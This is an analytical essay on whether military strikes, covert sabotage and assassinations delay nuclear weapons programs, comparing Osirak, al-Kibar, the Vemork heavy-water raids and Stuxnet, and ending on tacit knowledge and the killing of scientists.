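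The figures critics of the raid quote most often are for the size of Iraq's nuclear program. Reiter writes that it had 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterwards. His sources are Jafar's memoir and a television interview that Khidhir Hamza, another Iraqi nuclear scientist, gave in February 2003, weeks before the American invasion of Iraq. Hamza is a doubtful witness. Hussein Kamal, Saddam's son-in-law, who had defected, called him a professional liar. The former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once written an article with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Former American officials, including the former CIA director James Woolsey, defended Hamza.

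+972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi* quotes another figure, from the journalist Bob Woodward, of 5,000 people in the covert program. So the growth was probably large even if the exact numbers are wrong. But the post-raid figures have no clear date and may describe a program that had been growing for most of a decade. Some of that growth could have happened without the raid, since Iraq was fighting Iran from 1980 to 1988 and the Iranian revolution had already increased Iraq's interest in a bomb. Staff and money also don't measure progress, and Braut-Hegghammer found gross inefficiencies in the program that followed the raid.

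The work also moved out of sight, which the previous section called displacement. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty because leaving would have revealed Iraq's intentions. IAEA inspectors kept confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq built facilities they knew nothing about. According to the former weapons inspector Scott Ritter, the Soviet KGB taught the Iraqis to disperse industrial sites, hide their heat from reconnaissance, and fit walls that would blow away in an explosion but leave the rest of the structure standing for quick rebuilding.

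Iraq hadn't given up on plutonium entirely. In 1985, after France had declined to rebuild Osirak, it began planning a secret reactor called Project 182. The project never got beyond theoretical studies, and Iraq abandoned it in 1988, apparently because enrichment needed the resources. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more and a plan for 1,000. Jafar expected the centrifuges to be ready in 1993 or 1994, by which time Iraq would have had enough material for one bomb. Albright estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995, and for three a year by 1997.

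After invading Kuwait, Iraq also tried a shortcut to a bomb. It planned to use about 50 centrifuges to enrich some 14 kilograms of uranium from 80 percent to 93 percent, then combine it with the roughly 12 kilograms that France had delivered in 1980 and that the raid had left intact. Some UN inspectors later speculated that Iraq could have assembled a device by mid-1991. Reiter thinks Iraq was further away, since it had not yet built the centrifuges or mastered the production of uranium hexafluoride. In early 1991 the American-led coalition bombed many of Iraq's nuclear sites, and UN inspectors then dismantled what remained of the program.

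### Whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb

Tamsett argues that the outcome justifies the raid. Iraq had no bomb in 1991, and he thinks this is because it had to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment and could not overcome the supply, scientific and engineering problems that followed. He adds that the raid drew attention to Iraq's ambitions and made sensitive equipment harder to buy. Reiter responds to the claim about equipment by listing what Iraq bought in the 1980s, including an electromagnetic plant for separating uranium isotopes, built by Yugoslavs, and centrifuge technology from West Germany. He also notes that the raid revealed no new evidence of a weapons program, and that Israel had publicly complained about one since the late 1970s.

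Tamsett's first point is harder to dismiss. Braut-Hegghammer describes the raid's effects as mixed because she agrees that it forced Iraq onto a more difficult and time-consuming technical route. The Duelfer Report, the 2004 American investigation of Iraq's weapons, similarly states that the raid and Iraq's failure to replace the reactor "compelled" a more clandestine enrichment program by the mid-1980s, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005).

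Most of the disagreement is about whether inspections would have worked. If Israel had not attacked, the reactor had started in 1982, and Iraq had secretly made plutonium at the rate its own scientists expected, it would have had 8 kilograms by 1986. Jafar estimated that the enrichment program would have produced its first bomb's worth of material in 1993 or 1994, so the raid would have caused a delay of seven or eight years. At the CIA's rate, Iraq would have needed until 1990 to make the plutonium, and the delay would have been three or four years. But if inspectors or French technicians had caught the diversion early, Iraq would have got almost no plutonium from Osirak. The raid would then have delayed nothing, and it would have sped up Iraq's progress toward a bomb if Iraq would otherwise have started a secret program later or never.

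The seven or eight years cover only the delay in getting material, and Iraq also had to build a weapon. In 1991, after years of generous funding, its scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design, such as the explosive lenses that compress the core and the device that releases the first neutrons. Most of these problems were the same for plutonium and uranium bombs. Reiter infers that Iraq would not have had a bomb by 1991 even without the raid. Hamza made statements that support both sides. He said that without the raid Iraq would have had a bomb by 1990, which would have required a much smaller staff to solve the same problems faster. But he also said that after the raid the program was on course for six bombs a year.

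The claim that the raid accelerated Iraq's program depends heavily on the memoirs and interviews of Iraqi scientists. One of them, Imad Khadduri, even says that the weapons program began only after the attack. A scientist who had worked for Saddam might well prefer to say that Israel provoked the program. Reiter calls Khadduri's claim an overstatement and says that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to build a weapon, although Reiter's source for this is Hamza. Betts says only that there is no evidence of delay and that the attack "may actually have accelerated" the program.

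That caution seems right. There is good evidence that Saddam became more committed, and the hidden enrichment program was a greater danger than a safeguarded reactor under daily French observation. Whether the program would have given Iraq a bomb sooner, and by how much, depends on what an erratic dictator would have done if Israel had left him alone. Reactors were not a choke point for Iraq, because it had people who could work on enrichment and suppliers willing to sell it the parts.

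### Al-Kibar

The objections to the raid on Osirak mostly do not apply to Syria. The reactor at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, was designed to run on natural uranium metal, with graphite to slow the neutrons. Reactors of this kind produce plutonium efficiently, and France had declined to sell Iraq one. Syria never declared al-Kibar to the IAEA, so there were no inspectors or foreign safeguards to evade. According to *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026), American intelligence agencies later concluded that North Korea had helped build the reactor.

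Israeli aircraft destroyed the unfinished reactor on 6 September 2007. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until 2018. Syria denied that it had been building a reactor and did not retaliate. Each government's conduct made the other's easier. Retaliation would have drawn attention to what Israel had hit, and because Israel did not boast about the strike, President Bashar al-Assad had less humiliation to avenge. He also had little prospect of winning a war against Israel, so Israel's silence may have mattered less than it seems. Syria still did not retaliate after the United States published its evidence in April 2008.

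The IAEA asked to see the site that year. Syria refused at first, then allowed a single inspection, which found traces of uranium. After that, Syria obstructed the agency. It also cleared the ruins. In 2011 the agency concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor (The National, *IAEA and Syria hail progress on resolving Assad's nuclear secrets*, 2026), and its board found Syria in breach of its safeguards obligations. The investigation made little progress until 2024, when Assad, in the last year of his rule, let inspectors take samples at three related locations. At one, they found processed natural uranium, which the Arms Control Association (2025) reports was partly consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate to uranium oxide.

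Assad fell at the end of 2024, and the new government gave the IAEA unrestricted access. On 17 July 2026 the government wrote to the agency disclosing a store of nuclear material. Inspectors who went there in August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach it (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Al-Monitor, 2026). The IAEA confirmed that Syria had made the fuel itself. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, called the reactor "almost completed" at the time of the strike and very efficient at producing weapons-usable material (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). He added that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged".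 On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted unanimously to end the investigation (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear activities*).

Grossi's caution about intentions is proper for an inspector, but Syria never claimed a civilian purpose for the reactor because it denied that the reactor existed. One piece of a weapons program does seem to be missing, since inspectors have not reported a plant for separating plutonium. The Algemeiner's *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*, an opinion article, lists North Korean help with plutonium separation among the open questions. Betts treated the lack of a separation plant in Iraq as nearly decisive. Few people would say that the lack of one made al-Kibar harmless, which is another reason to give it less weight in the Iraqi case.

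The hidden fuel is the best evidence that the reactor at al-Kibar was a choke point. The strike left Syria with tens of tonnes of finished fuel rods and a stock of graphite but no reactor to put them in, and as far as anyone knows, Syria could do nothing with them for almost nineteen years.

The discovery also shows gaps in what outsiders knew about the program. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that when Syria's civil war began in 2011, the IAEA had no specific information showing beyond doubt where the fuel was. According to Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected store, known as Site 99, for about two years before inspectors were let in, which happened only after Syria had a new government. Israel could stop the program in 2007 without finding the fuel because it had found the reactor,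 but the fuel would have been ready for use if Syria had been able to build another reactor elsewhere.

### Why Syria did not rebuild

Syria and Iraq both got their reactors from abroad, but Iraq could turn to other suppliers and had scientists who could start on a different route to a weapon. Syria depended on North Korea for a design that few countries would have provided to a secret customer, and it is not known to have tried to enrich uranium. Syria may have had some expertise of its own, because the fuel plant would have needed skilled workers to make 55 tonnes of fuel rods, but it is unclear how much of that skill was Syrian and how much was North Korean.

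Exposure also made it harder for Syria to rebuild. Al-Kibar had been useful to Assad only while it was secret. After 2007, Israel, the United States and the IAEA were all looking for traces of a Syrian program, and a second reactor would have been another large building that needed cooling and that satellites could find. Israel had also shown that it would bomb a reactor. Axios reports that several research and storage sites survived the strike but were mostly inactive.

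The civil war then made a new reactor nearly impossible. Fighting spread across the country in 2011, and in 2014 the Islamic State took over most of Deir ez-Zor. It is hard to say how far the strike itself stopped Syria, because the government had only about three and a half years of relative peace before the war in which to start again. Iraq brought back Jafar within three months of the Osirak raid, but it did not start its secret replacement reactor for four years, and the Duelfer Report dates the more clandestine enrichment program to the mid-1980s. Observers judging Iraq three and a half years after the raid might well have called it a lasting success.

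The strike on al-Kibar is nonetheless more likely to have prevented a bomb than the raid on Osirak. The reactor was nearly ready, its fuel was already made or being made, and nobody was inspecting it. Had it started in 2008, it could have run for about three years before the civil war, and perhaps longer, which is ample time for a reactor of this type to make plutonium. The later collapse of the Syrian state made the delay caused by the strike permanent, much as the Gulf War and the inspections after it did in Iraq. Neither case therefore shows that bombing alone can permanently prevent a weapon, because a war contributed to both outcomes.

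### Which programs come back

| | Iraq in 1981 | Syria in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Main facility | One reactor site, declared and inspected | One reactor, secret |
| Skill at home | Enough to begin enrichment | Some fuel-making, little else known |
| Suppliers after the raid | Many, in several countries | None known |
| Publicity | Israel announced the raid | Israel silent, Syria in denial |
| Leader's response | More money and staff, in secret | Hid the evidence |
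| Known rebuilding | Yes, by way of enrichment | No |

Iraq and Syria each depended on a single site, so that dependence cannot explain why they responded differently. It made the raids feasible but did not determine whether either country would revive its program.

Publicity may have played a part. Israel had publicly humiliated Saddam, who had promised to confront it, and he told Jafar that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israel. Assad could pretend that nothing important had happened. But Saddam's determination would have achieved little without physicists, oil money and willing suppliers. Assad may also have wanted a bomb as much after the strike as before it. Syria kept the fuel rods behind walls for the rest of his rule, which could mean that he hoped to use them one day, or only that he had no way to get rid of 73 tonnes of incriminating metal.

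Two cases with several differences between them are too few to isolate the difference that mattered. Domestic skill and access to suppliers are the most plausible predictors of whether a state rebuilds its program, mainly because bombs destroy buildings and leave most of the expertise alone. They also explain why Iraq pressed on after the attack and Syria did not, which the stage of each program does not explain. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that a state with a more advanced program is more likely to press on after an attack. Measured by facilities, Syria in 2007 was arguably further along than Iraq in 1981. Syria had a nearly finished reactor suited to making plutonium and the fuel to run it, while Iraq had an unsuitable reactor and, by her account, no organized weapons program. Her hypothesis fits the two cases better if "advanced" refers to what a country's own people can do or learn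 to do, and not to what foreigners have built on its territory.

How a state makes fissile material also affects how vulnerable its program is to bombing. A reactor that makes useful amounts of plutonium is a single large structure that can't be split among several buildings. Centrifuges, which enrich uranium, are small enough to make in workshops, install underground and move. Iraq had turned to them by the end of the 1980s. Reiter observes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all sought to disperse and hide their facilities after 1981. Syria still had its reactor in one building 26 years after Osirak, but a government able to pursue either route had good reason to prefer enrichment, because no single enrichment building was as easy to find or as hard to replace as a reactor.

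## Covert sabotage: Norwegian heavy water and Stuxnet

Centrifuges may be hard to bomb, but they are delicate and depend on computer controls and often on foreign parts, so governments have also tried to sabotage them. Covert sabotage does damage without an open attack and leaves the target uncertain about the cause.

Both features should make retaliation less likely. Leaders who have suffered no open attack can pretend that nothing important happened, as Assad did after al-Kibar. They will also find it hard to justify hitting back if they don't know who did the damage, or whether anyone did. Uncertainty should slow repairs as well. Engineers know what broke and why after an air raid, but they have to find the cause of a run of unexplained failures before they can fix it. If they guess wrong, the replacement machines will break in the same way.

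However, heavier damage exposes the sabotage sooner. Suppose an attacker can break 50 machines a month with a 2 percent monthly chance of discovery, or 500 a month with a 40 percent chance. The slower attack lasts 50 months on average and destroys about 2,500 machines before discovery. The faster one lasts two and a half months on average and destroys about 1,250. An attacker in a hurry might still prefer the faster pace, which destroys more than twice as many machines in the first year.

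### Heavy water from Vemork

The Allied campaign against Vemork, a hydroelectric and chemical plant in southern Norway, is the oldest case. Vemork produced heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms carry an extra neutron. Heavy water slows neutrons while absorbing very few, so a reactor with enough of it can run on natural uranium. German physicists had set aside graphite, the main alternative, after measurements on impure samples made it look unsuitable. They therefore depended on Vemork, which Germany had captured in 1940, because no other plant made heavy water on an industrial scale.

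The first British attempt to destroy the equipment failed in November 1942, when two gliders carrying 34 commandos crashed. In all, 41 men died, including survivors whom the Germans executed. On the night of 27 February 1943 a small party of Norwegian commandos trained in Britain got into the plant, blew up the cells that concentrated the heavy water, and escaped. About 500 kilograms of heavy water drained away, and nobody died.

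The raiders did not try to disguise the sabotage. They feared that the Germans would take revenge on local people, so they left a British submachine gun behind to put the blame on soldiers from Britain. Villagers were safer if the Germans could tell who was responsible. The Germans also knew exactly what to repair, and the plant was producing again within months.

In November 1943 more than a hundred American bombers attacked Vemork. Most of the bombs missed, and the raid killed about 20 civilians. The heavy-water equipment in the basement largely survived, but the Germans expected more raids and decided to move the remaining stock to Germany. The barrels had to cross a deep lake on a railway ferry, the *Hydro*. Norwegian saboteurs hid a time bomb in its hull, choosing a Sunday sailing because it carried fewer passengers. They had asked their superiors in London whether the cargo was worth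 the danger to local people, and were told to go ahead. The ferry sank on 20 February 1944, killing 18 people, 14 of them Norwegian crew and passengers.

The whole campaign killed about eighty people, roughly half of them on the attackers' side. This was far from mass killing, though the saboteurs on the lake knew that civilians would probably drown.

Many historians doubt that the campaign stopped a bomb, because Germany was not close to one. The German army had given up on a quick weapon by 1942, and the country never built huge plants like those the American project needed. In early 1945 German physicists tried to start a reactor with about one and a half tonnes of heavy water, but it failed to sustain a chain reaction. Kurt Diebner, one of the program's leaders, later blamed the loss of Norwegian heavy water for Germany's failure to get a reactor working. His explanation is plausible,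 but Germany, which was losing the war, would still have had to run the reactor for months, separate the plutonium and design a weapon.

So the sabotage probably delayed a German reactor but made little difference to Germany's chances of building a bomb. The Allies could not have known this at the time. Heavy water was a choke point only because the Germans had chosen a reactor design that needed it. The Americans purified their graphite and built reactors without heavy water, and better measurements of graphite might have led Germany to do the same.

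### How Stuxnet worked

Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, fits the definition of covert sabotage much better. Most analysts attribute it to the United States and Israel. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) used its code and images of the plant to reconstruct how it worked, and found two quite different attacks, both intended to break centrifuge rotors.

Centrifuge rotors at Natanz broke so often that a few extra failures would not have looked like an attack. Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, was based on an old European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan had stolen. Iran never got it to run reliably, but could build the machines faster than they broke. Iran also built a protection system that closed valves around a failing centrifuge so that the rest of the cascade could keep working.

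The plant's control systems had no connection to the internet, so someone had to carry the software in. An early version spread only when an engineer opened an infected configuration file, perhaps from a USB stick. A later one copied itself over local networks and removable drives. Langner thinks the attackers targeted contractors, who had weaker security than the plant and unknowingly brought infected laptops inside.

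The early version attacked the centrifuges through their protection system, closing valves so that uranium gas kept flowing in but could not get out. The rising pressure strained the rotors. Before each attack it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, which it then replayed in a loop to the control room. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), this attack was apparently active by late 2007 and affected six of the 18 cascades in a module. Langner calculates that the attackers could have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the code monitored the machines closely and stopped short of that. The attackers apparently wanted rotors to wear out early, in numbers that the operators would attribute to bad luck.

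In 2009 the attackers switched to the simpler method of changing the rotors' speed. An IR-1 normally spins at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The software set the speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it set the speed to 120 and then back to normal, which took 50 minutes in all. High speed strains a rotor, and slowing down or speeding up also takes it through critical speeds at which it vibrates and may break.

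The centrifuges may never have reached the highest or lowest speed that Stuxnet commanded. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) calculated from the programmed acceleration that 15 minutes was probably too short to reach the top speed, although the centrifuges might still have spun fast enough to destroy their rotors. The slowdown may have reduced the speed by less than a fifth before the attack ended.

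Many accounts of Stuxnet combine its two attacks and describe the software replaying recorded readings while it changed the centrifuges' speeds. Langner says only the pressure attack replayed readings. The speed attack suspended the normal control program, so the values in the controller's memory stopped updating and any screen displaying them would have shown the last normal speed. Because rotor speed hardly varies in normal operation, the frozen number looked right. This disguise was cruder than the replay, and Langner points out that staff in the hall could have heard 164 centrifuges slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

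### What happened at Natanz

Albright and colleagues looked for Stuxnet's effects in the IAEA's quarterly inspection reports. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges, more than a tenth of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in an ordinary year. Iran therefore seems to have lost about as many centrifuges within a few months as it might otherwise have lost in a year.

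Most of the visible damage was in one module of 18 cascades, each with 164 centrifuges. Twelve of these cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009 and only six in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected the centrifuges in 11 of the 18.

Albright and colleagues call Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the centrifuge breakage but do not claim to have proved it. The normal motor frequency written into the code, 1,064 cycles per second, almost exactly matches the figure officials gave them for the IR-1, but they could not confirm that Natanz used the models of power equipment the code searched for. A batch of badly made centrifuges could also have caused the breakage, though it would be odd for such a batch to run for months before failing. Langner accepts that the problems of 2009 could have had an entirely different cause. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted in November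 2010 that hostile software had caused trouble in a limited number of centrifuges, while the head of Iran's atomic agency said his staff had caught it before it did any harm.

Iran's output of enriched uranium rose during the attack, from about 80 to 120 kilograms a month according to the Cato Institute, a research organization in Washington. Inspection data show that the damaged module had six cascades enriching in November and six at the end of January, so most of the disconnected centrifuges had probably been spinning without uranium in them. That could explain how output rose while so many centrifuges were failing. Albright and colleagues suspect that the operators replaced broken centrifuges first in the cascades that were producing. The plant used more raw uranium for each kilogram of product after February 2010, so it may have been running less efficiently.

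### How long the delay was

Estimates of the delay range from nothing to five years or more. The longest is from the security company Kaspersky Lab, which said Stuxnet may have set back an Iranian weapon by five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* Langner estimates two years. Slayton's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) puts the setback at less than three months. The political scientist Jon Lindsay concluded in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

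Barzashka (2013) is the most skeptical. In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, she calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and argues that the 2009 version may even have helped Iran. In passages quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, she says that the IAEA's data show no setback during the attack, that Iran began protecting its facilities more carefully, and that it could progress quietly while the rest of the world believed its program was crippled. She grants that the program might have grown faster without Stuxnet.

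That concession matters because the length of the delay depends on what Iran would otherwise have done. From November 2009, about 24 cascades were enriching uranium in the two working modules. If Iran would otherwise have run *N* cascades of equal quality, they would have matched a year's output from 24 cascades in 12 × 24/*N* months. Each year at 24 cascades therefore delayed Iran by 12 × (1 − 24/*N*) months.

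| Cascades Iran would otherwise have run | Delay for each year at 24 cascades |
|---|---|
| 24, the number it did run | None |
| 30, the number in mid-2009 | 2.4 months |
| 53, all those installed at the peak | 6.6 months |

The middle row is close to Slayton's figure. Langner's figure of two years would be right only if Iran lost much more than its mid-2009 capacity, for instance by postponing a large expansion for several years. Even the middle row assumes that Stuxnet caused the whole decline and that the number of cascades limited production. But output rose while the number of cascades fell, so better operation of the remaining machines clearly mattered too.

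A February 2011 update from Albright's institute drew a similar distinction. It said the attack slowed the plant's expansion but did not delay the build-up of low-enriched uranium, as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Stuxnet Failed to Stop or Delay LEU*. The institute added that centrifuges may be harder to destroy by cyberattack than often believed. Another passage from the update, quoted in the Iran Times, makes the losses look more serious. Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1s. It had already installed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 to ordinary breakage, which left enough for another 2,000 to 5,000. Losing 1,000 more to Stuxnet would have used up between a fifth and a half of that reserve.

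If materials really were that scarce, Iran would have struggled to replace the centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed. Langner thinks Iran had plenty, by his count about 4,000 operating in the summer of 2010 and another 5,000 ready to go into service. He argues that destroying every operating centrifuge at once would have set Iran back by no more than two years, and notes that Pakistan still built nuclear weapons after an earthquake destroyed 4,000 of its centrifuges in 1981. According to the Cato Institute, Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

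The longer estimates therefore look doubtful. A delay of a few months fits the inspection data best, and a longer one is possible only if Iran had been about to expand enrichment quickly.

### The cost of attack and defense

Slayton thinks that cyberspace does not favor the attacker when the goal is to damage machinery. Many officials and analysts think it favors the attacker in general, because an attacker needs to find only one flaw while the defender has to fix them all. Slayton thinks this is roughly right for stealing information. But to break centrifuges without getting caught, the Stuxnet attackers had to understand the plant as well as its computers. Much of what engineers know about running an industrial process is tacit knowledge, which they pass on to one another and never write down. Spies have to get it from people, which is slow, expensive and dangerous.

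*Author's Response to Article Review 83* (Slayton, 2017) estimates, only to an order of magnitude, that Stuxnet cost the attackers hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions. Langner's analysis helps explain the attackers' costs. He thinks they must have tested the software on a full working copy of an IR-1 cascade containing real uranium gas, because empty centrifuges would respond differently.

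Malone (2012), a US Army major, got the opposite result in his master's thesis, *Offense-defense balance in cyberspace*. He calculated that the defender spent seven dollars for every dollar the attackers spent on Stuxnet. His general model adds up ordinary hardware, software and wages on each side. Slayton attributes most of the expense of Stuxnet to intelligence, which the attackers plainly needed but which is much harder to price from public sources. Her ratio is more believable because it includes intelligence, though neither estimate is precise.

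The ratio is also a poor measure of whether the attack was worthwhile. Slayton estimates that both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at around $10 billion a year. At that rate, even a three-month delay would be worth about $2.5 billion to the attackers, several times what they probably spent. A government can rationally spend more than its opponent if it cares enough about the result. Slayton accepts this and warns that a determined enemy may also spend what it takes to attack power grids and factories.

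Lindsay also argues that cyber weapons slightly increase the advantage of states that are already powerful, because turning a computer intrusion into physical damage is so complex. Early commentary had presented Stuxnet as a sign that weak states and small groups would soon be able to cripple strong states. Langner disagrees with Lindsay about later attackers. He says that Stuxnet took a state's resources to develop, but that criminals or weaker states could copy its techniques and use them on easier targets, such as power stations and chemical plants built to standard designs. Both could be right, since a secret enrichment plant is among the hardest targets.

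### Discovery and Iran's response

Somebody submitted a sample of the early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no security company recognized it. The later version was much more conspicuous because it used several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates to spread. A small Belarusian antivirus company came across it in 2010. The attackers had left the early version's code, switched off, inside the later one, and Langner believes that without this leftover code nobody might ever have found the early version.

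By then Stuxnet had spread to computers in many countries. *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War* (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011) gives a total of more than 60,000 infected machines, over half of them in Iran. Langner puts the worldwide total at roughly 100,000. Albright and colleagues describe the spread as apparently unintentional. Langner thinks the attackers expected and accepted it, since the software sent them the names and addresses of infected machines, which could have helped them find contractors and secret nuclear sites. The physical damage was still limited because the code attacked only equipment arranged like that at Natanz.

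The attackers lost control of the operation in August 2010, when Iran's telecommunications provider blocked the connections they used to monitor and update the software. They could not switch off the copies already inside the plant's controllers. In November Iran briefly stopped enrichment at Natanz without explaining why. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010), in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, suggested that Stuxnet might have been responsible. Iran may have been dealing with new damage or cleaning its computers.

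As the theory of covert sabotage would predict, Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with open military force, but secrecy may not have been the reason. Lindsay argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is working, that is, when both sides already have good reason to avoid a war. Iran still held back after 2012, when American officials more or less confirmed the operation to *The New York Times*, so uncertainty about who was responsible cannot have been the only reason for its restraint.

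Slayton judges that Stuxnet probably strengthened Iran's determination to enrich uranium and spurred it to develop defensive and offensive cyber forces. Another article from the Cato Institute describes cyberattacks from late 2012 that American intelligence linked to Iran, and suggests that Iran may still have wanted revenge. The link to Stuxnet is hard to prove, because Iran had other grievances, including economic sanctions, and many states were building cyber forces then. A contributor to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about military affairs, advises being skeptical both of claims that such operations provoke a backlash and of claims that they do not.

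### What sabotage buys, and why it wears out

Besides gaining time, Stuxnet benefited the United States by making an Israeli raid look less urgent, since Iran's program appeared to be in trouble. Israel had proposed bombing Natanz, and Slayton notes that Washington wanted to avoid that. On this view, Stuxnet could have succeeded even if it delayed Iran by only a few weeks, provided that Israeli leaders believed it was working.

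This kind of benefit depends on secrecy more than the damage does. As long as Iran's engineers did not suspect an attack, they had good reason to blame the old design, the suppliers or themselves. Langner thinks undermining their confidence was part of the plan. Suppose the engineers put the chance of sabotage at 1 percent before a burst of failures, and such a burst is ten times as likely with sabotage as without it. By Bayes' rule, they should then raise the chance to about 9 percent, and they will probably keep looking for bad parts. If they have already discovered one attack and start at 30 percent, the same burst raises the chance to about 81 percent, and they will check the computers first.

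Parts of the method remained usable after Stuxnet was exposed. Software companies can repair flaws in an operating system within weeks, but Langner points out that the attack on the controllers used their normal features, which manufacturers cannot remove so easily. The rotors were also as fragile after 2010 as before. However, a wary owner could inspect laptops, compare what the screens showed with independent measurements, and listen to the machines. Suspicion remained a burden on Iran even after the software was gone, because every imported part and every contractor was a possible threat.

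Sabotage this precise can also stop working even if the target never discovers it. Langner found that Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the pressure attack useless. An attacker who wants to hold a program back for decades therefore needs a steady supply of new methods, and each needs fresh intelligence about the plant. AI that finds software flaws quickly could make the break-in easier, although *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports no consensus even on whether cyberspace favors attackers today. The attacker would still have to learn how to break a particular machine without anyone noticing, either from people who had worked with it or from experiments on a copy.

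## Killing scientists and the loss of know-how

Engineers who understand a broken centrifuge can rebuild it, so some governments have tried to kill the engineers. A killing delays a program only if the victim could do something better than any colleague could quickly learn to do it. How often that is true depends on how much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb exists only in people's heads.

### Skill that nobody has written down

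Explicit knowledge can be recorded in words, diagrams or computer files, and anyone with a copy can use it. Tacit knowledge, such as the know-how the Stuxnet attackers needed, comes from practice, and people may be unable to put it fully into words. Most people who ride a bicycle could not explain how they do it. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh applied this distinction to nuclear weapons in "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (1995, also in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996).

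They argued, against the common view, that nuclear weapons could in a sense be uninvented. Explicit knowledge would survive, since the physics is in libraries all over the world, but skills decay without practice and die with the people who have them unless younger people learn them first. If every country stopped designing and making nuclear weapons for perhaps two generations, a later government would in a sense have to reinvent them, even if it had all the old drawings.

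Some of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of the design. By 1945 the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff. Much of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting high explosives without cracks or bubbles and setting off the whole explosive shell at almost the same instant. In 18 months the laboratory received more than 20,000 castings for test implosions and rejected many others.

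MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers by then had computer programs of up to a million lines, but the programs left out important physics. Designers considered a prediction pretty good if the bomb's measured yield came within 25 percent of it. To fill the gaps, they relied on judgment, which they had acquired by working beside experienced colleagues and seeing test results. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One man had tried to put all of this knowledge into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't. Estimates of the number of good designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

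None of the early programs built a bomb much faster than the Americans did, even in countries that had the drawings, which suggests that drawings alone are not enough.

| Country | Start to first test | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3 years (1942–1945) | None |
| Soviet Union | 4 years (1945–1949) | A spy's detailed description of the American bomb |
| Britain | 5 years (1947–1952) | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
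| France | 5 years (1955–1960) | None known |
| China | About 9 years (1955–1964) | Shredded but legible Soviet papers |

Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design and still took several years to master implosion.

The table overstates the difficulty of design, because its years include the time spent producing fissile material and because some programs, such as Britain's, had fewer resources than the American one. The designers also had a motive to stress their own judgment, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and their experience was mostly with compact, sophisticated weapons. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a bomb using only unclassified material. They produced a workable design on paper, though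 they did not have to cast any explosives. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that a crude bomb might need much less skill, and that a civilian nuclear industry provides some of the knowledge a weapons program needs.

MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence also suggests a rough limit on what killing scientists can achieve. Even if an attacker killed every skilled person in a program, the state could start again with new recruits, and several countries have acquired the skills within a decade, starting with little or nothing. To make the loss permanent, the attacker would have to keep killing or deterring everyone who tried to relearn them. The uninvention MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine requires no killing, because it happens when people stop practicing the skills.

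### Which programs a killing could hurt

If tacit knowledge matters, a small, new or isolated team should be vulnerable and a large trained workforce should not. Suppose a program needs 20 separate skills, and each specialist has a one-in-three chance of dying in an attack. If two people have each skill, the program has about a 91 percent chance of losing at least one skill completely. The chance falls to 8 percent with five people per skill and to about 0.03 percent with ten.

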